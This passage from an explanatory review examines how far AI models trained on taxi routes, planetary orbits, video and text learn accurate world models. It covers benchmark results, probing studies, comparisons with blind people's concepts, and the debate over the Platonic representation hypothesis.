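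The model makes impossible moves because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a 1,600-dimensional space, and it mainly uses a few hundred of those dimensions. The representations overlap, so activating one intersection partly activates others. Normally the right intersection is the most active. Late in a long trip, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the right intersection weakens while the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. These errors are systematic, which would explain why random errors didn't reproduce the strange map.

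The trips used to reconstruct the map made such errors more likely because their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The test of equivalent routes had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the model placed the taxi at the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes, and the errors in the failed pairs occurred later, during the continuations.

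Strengthening the signal for the right intersection after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate under detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so an accurate map was evidently not enough for reliable navigation.

The original conclusion still largely holds for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of the intersections in these models to the same standard, and the models almost never passed the detour test. The earlier linear probe had read the right intersection more than 90% of the time in the same models, so how much of a map they contain depends partly on the method of reading it.

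### Orbits without gravity

A model may also learn a correct description of its data that is less general than the one researchers hoped for. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between masses, F = G m₁m₂ / r², which also applies to falling apples and tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on about 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, including in solar systems outside the training data. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using a few correct forces as examples, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for a formula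 that fit the predicted forces, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the size of the force on it can't be worked out from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in one test by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. In the test that produced the formulas, they gave the model two correct forces from every solar system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. A simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. The model therefore failed because of what it had extracted from its training data, or at least because of what it could reuse.

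Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than any other two tokens, so the model had to learn from data which intervals lay close together. It learned this only roughly, and its internal map showed a circular orbit as four fuzzy clumps. In a simplified test, when the number of intervals doubled, the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

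Giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed this problem but let small errors build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the model robust to its own errors, and it then predicted orbits better than any version that used tokens.

Even then, the model didn't rely on Newton's force. With the previous 100 positions available, it represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly and the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues then cut its input to the last two positions, and the pattern reversed. The reason lies in the equation of motion. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, then for a short interval Δt

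r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt².

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict how the path bends, the model must calculate the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, however, it can fit an ellipse and extend the curve without calculating any force.

The model that used ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. So rewarding accurate prediction more strongly would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian model by limiting how many past positions it could use, and they knew in advance which limit suited the problem. Their sun also had a fixed mass, whereas in the earlier data its mass varied, so two positions wouldn't have been enough to predict the next.

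### Imitating the nearest example

Video models trained on simple physics seem to have learned something cruder than a correct description of the motion. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained models on simulated videos of shapes that moved at constant speed, fell or collided according to classical mechanics. The models generated accurate videos when the speeds and sizes were within the training range. They also got better at new combinations of familiar elements when the training data included more combinations. But they failed at speeds and sizes outside the training range, and larger models with more data of the same kind didn't fix this.

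The models' failures suggest that they imitated the most similar training example. When the training videos showed only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed drifted towards one of those speeds. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares continued a video of a blue ball, it could turn the ball into a blue square. Colour had more influence than shape on which example the model followed.

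More recent benchmarks have found related weaknesses in other video models. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) cites Kang's results among the evidence that current models often violate conservation of momentum in collisions. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally do worse when the governing physical law changes during a scene than when a single law applies throughout.

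### Why accurate prediction can leave a model wrong

The link between prediction and causes has a gap that these experiments expose. Because the loss is an average, each situation counts only as much as it occurs in the data. If P(s) is the frequency of situation s, and D(pₛ‖qₛ) is the model's extra surprise there, then

average extra loss = Σ P(s) D(pₛ‖qₛ).

A model can be completely wrong about a situation that never occurs in its training data and still have the lowest possible training loss. A taxi that has just made a detour is no longer on the shortest route, so the shortest-route data have almost no examples of what to do next. The random walks include plenty of wrong turns, but a taxi that has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination appears in only 0.1% of training positions, compared with 5.4% of positions in the test. If the model's predictions at those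 positions were worse by one bit, its average training loss would rise by only 0.001 bits.

This explains why models trained on aimless behaviour often learn more than those trained on skilled behaviour. Vafa and colleagues (2024) also applied their detour test to the two Othello models. The one trained on random games kept making legal moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of play, because there were nearly 180 times as many random games. The taxi data are better evidence. The set with altered street lengths had 14 times as many tokens as the set of shortest routes, but the model trained on it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model. It was also the same size as the random-walk model. Variety of situations seems to have mattered more than the number of tokens.

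The rest of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a world model. The probes and edits test whether a model represents the state and uses it for the task it learned. The detours test whether its behaviour stays correct in unusual situations. Under the 2025 study's stricter standard, the model must also build on the same state when it learns a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models in that study. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 labelled examples. They checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and repeated this for 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network of the same design without the earlier training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84.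 Learning to predict 20 million games had therefore not helped the model base its labels on the board.

The model was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the models recover only enough of the board to choose a move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, which represents intersections with the same legal moves similarly. But the taxi model also had an accurate map, and the grouping made it more reliable, since mistaking one intersection for a similar one often does no harm. So the grouping alone doesn't show that a model lacks the full state, though it does show what next-token training rewards first. As the taxi model trained, it learned which moves were legal and roughly what direction the destination was in before it could reliably tell intersections apart.

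### Would broader data close the gap?

Broader data should remove the errors that come from situations the training data never covered. The random walks show this on a small scale, and Beckmann and colleagues concluded that data mattered more than the model's design or its training objective. But the data must include more kinds of questions as well as more kinds of situations. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million solar systems, but the model only ever had to predict where a planet would be next.

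The web is far more varied than the data in these experiments. Its pages give the masses of planets, the forces on bridges and the times of tides, and a model that had learned only that orbits are ellipses would predict many of these wrongly. Web pages also explicitly state Newton's law and the rules of Othello. A model trained on them can therefore learn from one paragraph what the Othello model had to infer from millions of games, although it might repeat a rule without being able to apply it.

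In another respect, the web is more like the championship games, because people mostly describe sensible actions and leave out the foolish ones that would show when the rules matter. A model trained only on accounts of competent cyclists would have the same gap as the taxi model trained on shortest routes, and may do poorly when asked how to recover from a bad wobble. Accident reports and beginners' questions fill some of this gap, but nobody has measured how much.

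Language models trained on broad data have had similar problems. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

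Later work has asked language models to simulate whole environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used text-based worlds in which a program describes a scene, an agent types an action such as opening a drawer, and the program describes the result. They had language models predict that result, which is what a world model in the strong sense does. In a household world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions matched the program's response word for word 65% of the time with no examples and 77% of the time with three. These scores may understate how often it predicted the right state, because a correct description in different words counted as wrong.

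The researchers then further trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 recorded sessions in the household world. It predicted the exact response 99.9% of the time. To check whether errors built up over a whole task, they had other AI agents plan inside the simulation, then replayed the agents' actions in the real program. On average, the replayed plans succeeded 96% as often as plans the agents had made in the real program. Broad pretraining had enabled the larger model to simulate the environment partially, and a modest amount of data from the environment was enough to make a small model's simulation nearly exact.

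The simulation was much less reliable for an online shop, where the replayed plans succeeded only 67% as often, even though the researchers had recorded 70,000 sessions there. They had given the model a full description of the household world's starting state, but the shop's search results depend on a catalogue, and the model had seen only part of it.

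## What text-trained models recover of the perceived world

Comparing text-trained models with independent records of the perceived world is one way to test how much the web's text reveals about things like how a lemon looks or how heavy a suitcase feels. These records include measurements of which colours look alike, the coordinates of cities, and volunteers' ratings of what they see, smell and do.

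### Colour, direction, place and time

Colour is a convenient case because psychologists have measured its structure. CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives each colour coordinates for its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2021) tested whether three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, had learned this structure. These models are tiny by current standards, but they were trained on text alone, unlike most leading models today.

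The researchers used a survey in which 51 people had each named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that people had called by that name. They also recorded the models' activations for the word, either in sentences from the web or in simple sentences such as "I have a red skirt". They then ranked the 153 pairs of colour words by similarity, once using a model's activations and once using the CIELAB coordinates, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

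BERT's best layer scored 0.26 on sentences from the web, and its layers averaged 0.20. A score of 0.26 means that if you pick two pairs of colours at random, the model's ranking of which pair is more alike matches human perception about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours' coordinates left no significant correlation. Counts of which words appear near each colour word scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

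A different test gave much more impressive scores but is weaker evidence. The researchers fitted a linear function from the models' activations to the coordinates of the 330 chips. The fraction of the variation it explained was 0.74 to 0.78 higher than when they reassigned the coordinates at random (the maximum is 1). But they represented each chip by the average of the activations for all the words people had used for it, so a chip that half the people called blue and half called green landed midway between those two words. The survey answers already put similar chips close together, so even arbitrary numbers for the 18 words would probably have allowed a good fit. The simple word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test.

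Text therefore carries a faint but real impression of how colours relate. The impression was clearer for warm colours than for cool ones, and weaker for words that often occur in fixed combinations. (In "red tape", for example, the word has nothing to do with how anything looks.)

A model can't identify which patch of light is red from the relations between colours alone. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect a model's words to what they describe. They typed out small grids with one marked cell, gave models including GPT-2 and GPT-3 some grids labelled with direction words, and asked for the labels of others. The largest version of GPT-3 could sometimes apply a word such as "right" correctly when its examples had included only related words such as "left".

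GPT-3 might have read about similar grids, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the directions together in some tests and scrambled them at random in others. Rotation keeps the relations between the words, since left is still the opposite of right, but scrambling destroys them. The model did better with rotated directions than with scrambled ones, which suggests that it was using relations it had learned from text. GPT-3 is now several generations old, but the experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations that a model trained on text can adapt to a new world with little exposure to it.

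In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines from the activations of Llama 2. This shows that the model organizes such facts in a usable form, but it is weak evidence about perception because web pages state coordinates and dates explicitly, and most people also learn them by reading.

Spatial relations between everyday objects are closer to what people perceive. Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. A linear probe could identify the relation almost perfectly, which isn't surprising on its own because each sentence names the relation. The more interesting question is whether the model arranges the relations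 like directions in physical space, where above and below are exactly opposite and both are at right angles to left.

The researchers represented each relation as a direction in the model's activations and measured how far each pair was from being exactly opposite. Unrelated directions would miss by about 90 degrees. At the deepest layer they examined, the results were:

| Pair | Miss in the full activations | Miss after reduction to a few dimensions |
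|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

Only left and right were close to opposite in the full activations. The other two pairs became neatly arranged after Tehenan and colleagues kept only the dimensions in which the relations differed most. Discarding the rest can make a pattern look tidier than it is, but it can also remove irrelevant detail, such as which object the sentence mentioned. The researchers also shifted the model's activations along these directions and report evidence that the model uses them to make predictions.

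### Ratings of thousands of words

Success with colours and directions might not extend to the rest of perception. *Grounding* theories predict that it won't. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes judging these theories by whether a text-trained model's concepts differ measurably from those of a learner with access to the world. If they don't, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for those concepts.

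*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, found that how closely models matched people depended on the type of concept. It compared four models with human ratings of about 4,442 words from two existing surveys, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. Seven of the 18 scales covered qualities not directly about the senses or the body, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured sensory experience, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five measured movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso.

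Each model rated the words four times under nearly the same instructions as the volunteers. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that it did.

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
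| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 reached human agreement on six of the 11 scales for the senses and movement. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini fell short on all 11.

In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues used several scales together to compare how similar all the words were to one another for the models and for people. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. All the models did badly on movement, but their results on the senses varied widely. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the scales that weren't directly sensory or motor, and about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

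GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision. They also agreed better on how easily people can picture a word and on touch, perhaps because photographs reveal something about texture. The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, since GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. But a general improvement in the models would not obviously favour vision, so the pattern is better evidence for an effect of images than a higher overall score would be.

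Low agreement doesn't prove that text lacks the information, because a model may interpret the scale differently from the volunteers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of sensory and motor strength. The model may already have had much of the relevant knowledge and learned from the added ratings how people use the scale. But those ratings also gave it information about perception, so the result doesn't fully establish whether the text lacked the information or the model had failed to extract it.

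More recent models give ratings fairly close to people's but differ from people in what they mention unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to colour, touch, emotion or their own movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better.

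In another experiment, the models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and other internal states, social content, and associations with other words. They then measured whether the models used each category for the same nouns as people did. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did, and they were much more similar to one another than to people. Larger models did not reliably do better on this task, although they had on the ratings. In a similar experiment with 236 other abstract words, the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 between people.

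Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover how a concept relates to the senses when asked, but don't draw on this knowledge as people do when answering freely. This is a smaller failure than lacking the knowledge, but it could matter in practice, because people who call an adviser for help don't say which physical details to consider. Post-training may also have taught the models to answer open questions like a dictionary, so the gap may partly reflect their style of answering. Many of the models were also trained on images, so the result can't be attributed to text alone.

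None of these ratings measures skill. Correctly rating "bicycle" as a word people experience through their legs would not help a model ride one.

### What people born blind know

Studying people blind from birth is another way to separate what language conveys from what sight adds. They are an imperfect stand-in for a language model because they can touch and hear, and encounter far less text.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked sighted people and people born blind to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed about everything except colour, though they differed in detail. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

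Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and how it lives, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. They measured how easily sighted people could describe each aspect of an animal's appearance. Colour was the easiest to describe, so if blind people learned mainly from descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, but they agreed least about it. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, and someone who knows that it flies can infer something about its shape. Colour is much harder to infer this way, since little about an elephant's way of life implies that it is grey.

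Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in the same year that statistical patterns in ordinary text also contain information about how animals look, even where nobody describes their appearance. The two explanations partly overlap, because a text in which bats appear among other mammals conveys both the category and the clues that go with it. Text can therefore give a language model facts about appearance that nobody wrote down, but only if they follow from something else in the text.

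Facts that people learn by description may also play little part in their thinking. In a study by Connolly and colleagues that *Haptic Compensation* also summarizes, most blind participants could correctly name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap between models' ratings and the properties the models listed freely. In blind people, this gap is clearly compatible with general intelligence.

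Blind and sighted people differ most where sighted people rely on looks. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, their similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals, such as a crow and a dove, than for places, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people in industrialized societies tend to compare animals by appearance, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature pay more attention to behaviour and habitat. So differing from the average sighted person isn't always a deficiency. A learner without sight may organize birds more as an ornithologist does, though nobody has yet tested whether blind and sighted experts agree more closely.

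*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a 2025 experiment in which blind and sighted participants conveyed words through silent gestures. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects too large or remote to handle, but equally often for objects they could handle, such as a banana. Text-trained models, by contrast, give their worst ratings for movement, which blind people experience directly.

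### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If text and images both record the same world, models trained separately on each might end up representing it in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. On this view, text and photographs are two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner will reconstruct the same objects from either.

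Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than a model that does one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. And networks tend to favour simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complicated alternatives.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. Suppose the world is a sequence of distinct events, and a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or were drawn from unrelated moments. It represents each observation as a list of numbers f. With enough data and a suitable world, the best solution satisfies

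f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a) is the probability of observing a, P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. For example, if umbrellas appear 10% of the time, wet pavements 5% of the time and both together 4% of the time, they occur together 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 8 times as often as chance, which gives 3 bits.

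If every event produced exactly one image and one sentence, umbrellas and wet pavements would occur together equally often in pictures and in text. A model trained on either would learn the same similarities, because the right-hand side of the equation depends only on how often things occur together.

Real text is nothing like this, since writers mention black sheep far out of proportion to their numbers because readers already assume that sheep are white. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires observations to lose no information. They ask how language could fully convey a total solar eclipse, or how an image could convey the belief in freedom of speech. For incomplete observations, they suggest the weaker claim that two models will agree only up to a limit set by the information their data share and by each model's capacity.

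To measure convergence, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Take a photograph of a lighthouse. A vision model finds the ten other images that it represents most similarly, and a language model does the same with the captions, without seeing the images. If A is the set of ten items chosen by the vision model and B the set chosen by the language model, the score for the lighthouse is

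s = |A ∩ B| / 10,

the share of the ten that the two sets have in common. The score for the two models is the average over all the items.

Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher, and so did stronger vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models agreed on average on about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or a sign of major disagreement. More detailed captions raised the scores, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

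Arranging colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs roughly reproduced the arrangement that people perceive. So did arranging them according to language models trained on text.

### Matching without paired examples

A stronger test of shared structure is to remove the pairing between words and images and see whether a program can restore it. This is like matching two maps of the same cities when one has no names. Someone could still find Paris on the unnamed map by matching its dots to the named cities so that all the distances agree. Ten cities can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, but usually only one or very few will fit.

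In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied this idea to concepts. They derived one set of similarities from text and another from images, then compared how well the two sets agreed when the concepts were paired correctly and incorrectly. The correct pairing tended to produce better agreement than almost any wrong one, and adding concepts made it easier to distinguish. This partly answers the argument that symbols can't connect to things without examples, because a learner given text and unlabelled pictures might work out many of the connections from the structure of the similarities alone. It would still need the pictures, and it could have trouble with symmetrical structures, in which several pairings fit almost equally well.

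In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues published a more ambitious system that translates between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts, without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. The system learns partly by translating an embedding into the other model's form and back, then comparing the result with the original. The main results are about text models, so they are better evidence that different models organize text alike than that text and images share a structure.

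Other researchers have matched images to words without paired data, but Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that one leading example used collections with only 100 categories. A program that can match the category "dog" to the word "dog" might be unable to match a particular photograph of a dog to its description.

### Larger samples and corrected measures

Koepke and colleagues suspected that the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis had the same limitation. With only 1,024 items, two models may have the same nearest neighbours simply because the collection contains few close matches. If it contains only one other car, that car will probably be a car's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, and a caption that names the same make in the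 language model.

They repeated the test with far more items. For one vision model and one language model, the average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the score based on only the nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score based on ten neighbours out of 15 million is a very demanding test, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of this size, so the measure can detect close agreement where it exists.

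Agreement didn't fall when the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the items as the collection grew. Text and images evidently lead models to similar broad categories, such as cars and lighthouses, but the models arrange the items within each category differently.

The tendency of better language models to agree more with the vision model was also weaker than it had seemed. It was no longer noticeable among one million items, with ten neighbours. Even with the original 1,024 items, newer language models that did well on tests of knowledge and reasoning agreed with the vision model less than expected from the earlier trend. The trend partly continued on the measures of text prediction that Huh and colleagues had used.

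In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a different problem, which affects measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. These measures give positive scores even to unrelated models, and the scores increase with the number of dimensions in the models' representations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which will be higher by chance alone for deeper models because they have more layers to try. Stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so they could appear to converge even if their representations had not become more alike.

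To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the images many times and recalculated the score, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of these meaningless pairings exceed, s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

s′ = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

A real score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, for example, while anything below the threshold becomes zero.

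The correction removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but on the measure based on ten nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise says that performance and similarity are linked only on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those items are.

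Koepke and colleagues dispute that this agreement is local. Gröger and colleagues also used 1,024 items, so ten neighbours made up about 1% of the collection. At that scale, models can share neighbours just by agreeing on broad categories. The two sets of results are compatible, but the larger collections show that the models agree more on broad categories than on specific neighbours.

Missing detail in the captions might explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from a collection with known categories. Longer descriptions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement between text and images was 51–58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, and 83–92% on a measure dominated by broad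 categories. They concluded that both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but organize it differently. But even a 500-word description leaves out a great deal, and Gemini may have omitted the details that led a vision model to represent two photographs of dogs similarly.

These findings matter less to the question of what text contains than the dispute over them suggests. A low alignment score doesn't prove that a language model lacks a fact about appearance, because two models can hold the same information and organize it differently. Nor does a high score show that a model has any particular fact. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection that such measures can't determine what a representation is about, because several things in the world may vary together. It recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks. *The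 Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' embeddings are aligned but rejects the inference that they are converging on reality, partly because the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation that models could converge on.

### Learning to see after learning to read

Some experiments test directly whether what a model has learned from text is useful for vision. Huh and colleagues describe one by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a trained vision model to a language model using only a linear function. The combined system could answer questions about images and caption them. The vision model processed the images, but such a simple connection would have been of little use unless the language model already organized its concepts in a way compatible with the vision model's.

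Sharma and colleagues asked language models to draw by writing computer code. They turned the code into pictures and used them to train a vision model, which learned decent representations of images even though the knowledge behind the pictures came from text. Drawing in code tests a model's knowledge of shape because a program for drawing a bicycle has to specify where the wheels go. But web pages contain many drawing programs, so some of this ability may come from those programs, which describe shape unusually explicitly.

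In 2025, Junlin Han and colleagues studied which text best prepares a language model to be connected to a vision system. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then gave each the same kind of visual training. Text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, improved the models' ability to reason about images. The ability to recognize what an image shows came more from a broad mix of text, and it depended more on the vision system and the visual training.

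## What images, video and robot data add

A language model connected to a vision system can learn from scraped images as well as text. What it gains depends on what information the images contain that their captions leave out, and on how much of that information the model uses.

### What a photograph contains

Photographs record shape, layout and texture far more fully than captions do. Someone writing about a kitchen may mention the broken oven but not the angle of the tap beside it, while a photograph of the oven includes the tap even if the photographer didn't care about it. Pictures therefore partly correct for writers' habit of mentioning only what is unusual. For example, most sheep in photographs are white, a detail writers usually leave out.

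A single photograph still leaves size and distance ambiguous. If an object of width X stands at distance Z from a camera with focal length f, the width of its image is

x = f X / Z.

Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a toy car near the camera can look the same as a real car farther away. People usually judge the distance by knowing how big cars are, and a model can learn the size of cars from text.

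Photographs also leave out motion. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its own video model, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On Physics-IQ, a test of predicting what happens next in filmed experiments, one version of the model scored 43.8 out of 100 starting from a single image and 59.7 starting from a video clip. Video still doesn't record force or touch, and it shows the results of other people's actions rather than the learner's own.

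### Tests of looking

Models often fail to use the information in a picture. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), vision-language models, which process images and text together, fail simple visual questions and often answer without using the image. A model can guess that a banana is yellow from the question alone, so training can reward it for ignoring the image.

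VSI-Bench, a test from late 2024 that asks questions about video tours of rooms, shows where prior knowledge helps and where it doesn't. People averaged 79%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged about 45%. The model was roughly as good as people at estimating the size of an object, which depends heavily on knowing how big such objects usually are. But at planning a route through the room, people scored about 95% and the model scored less than half that. Planning a route depends on where the furniture stands in that particular room, which a model can't learn from reading about furniture in general.

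That model is now several generations old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. Several recent benchmarks compare models with children, including *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) and BabyVision (January 2026). BabyVision uses puzzles that need very little language, such as following one line through a tangle or spotting a small difference between shapes. Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, scored 49.7%, which was lower than six-year-olds scored and well below the adult average of 94.1%.

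People solve these puzzles from the same pictures, so the pictures must contain enough information for someone who already knows how to interpret them. The tests can't show where that knowledge comes from. A better method may be able to extract it from billions of photographs, or it may depend on having moved through rooms and handled things.

### Can video models predict what happens next?

Video adds motion, and some researchers argue that a model can't predict the next frame well without learning physics. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested this by filming 66 real experiments, each twice and from three angles. In one, a line of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck that blocks the chain. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, usually with a written description that doesn't reveal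 the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

The researchers then compare the generated video with the real one. If R is the set of pixels where something moves in the real video and G is the same set for the generated video, one of their measures is

overlap = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|.

If each set has 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Other measures cover when the motion happens, how much of it there is and how closely the pixels match. On the final Physics-IQ score, 100% is the similarity between two real takes of the same experiment, and the best of the eight models scored 29.5%. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to how well they matched the experiments.

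Part of that gap came from the test itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos. One said that a ball rolled towards a rubber duck, without indicating how fast. In 59 videos, the scoring also picked up irrelevant movement. After they fixed these problems and tested six newer models, the scores ranged from about 25 to 35.

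Results for OpenAI's Sora 2 show that factors other than physics can substantially affect the score. In April 2026, better instructions raised the model's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely by stopping it from moving the camera. A single run in October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the original instructions. A video also loses points if it shows a physically possible outcome different from the one the researchers filmed.

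NVIDIA reported a Physics-IQ score of 59.7 for Cosmos 3, about twice the best score from early 2025. However, NVIDIA ran the test itself and used the original version, and Rädsch and colleagues note that developers now use Physics-IQ as a target. In their corrected ranking, another version of Cosmos 3 came fourth of six. Physical prediction has probably improved, but the scores don't establish by how much. Newer tests such as *PhysResponse* (2026) use controlled interventions rather than a comparison with one recorded outcome, so they come closer to testing what a system needs for planning.

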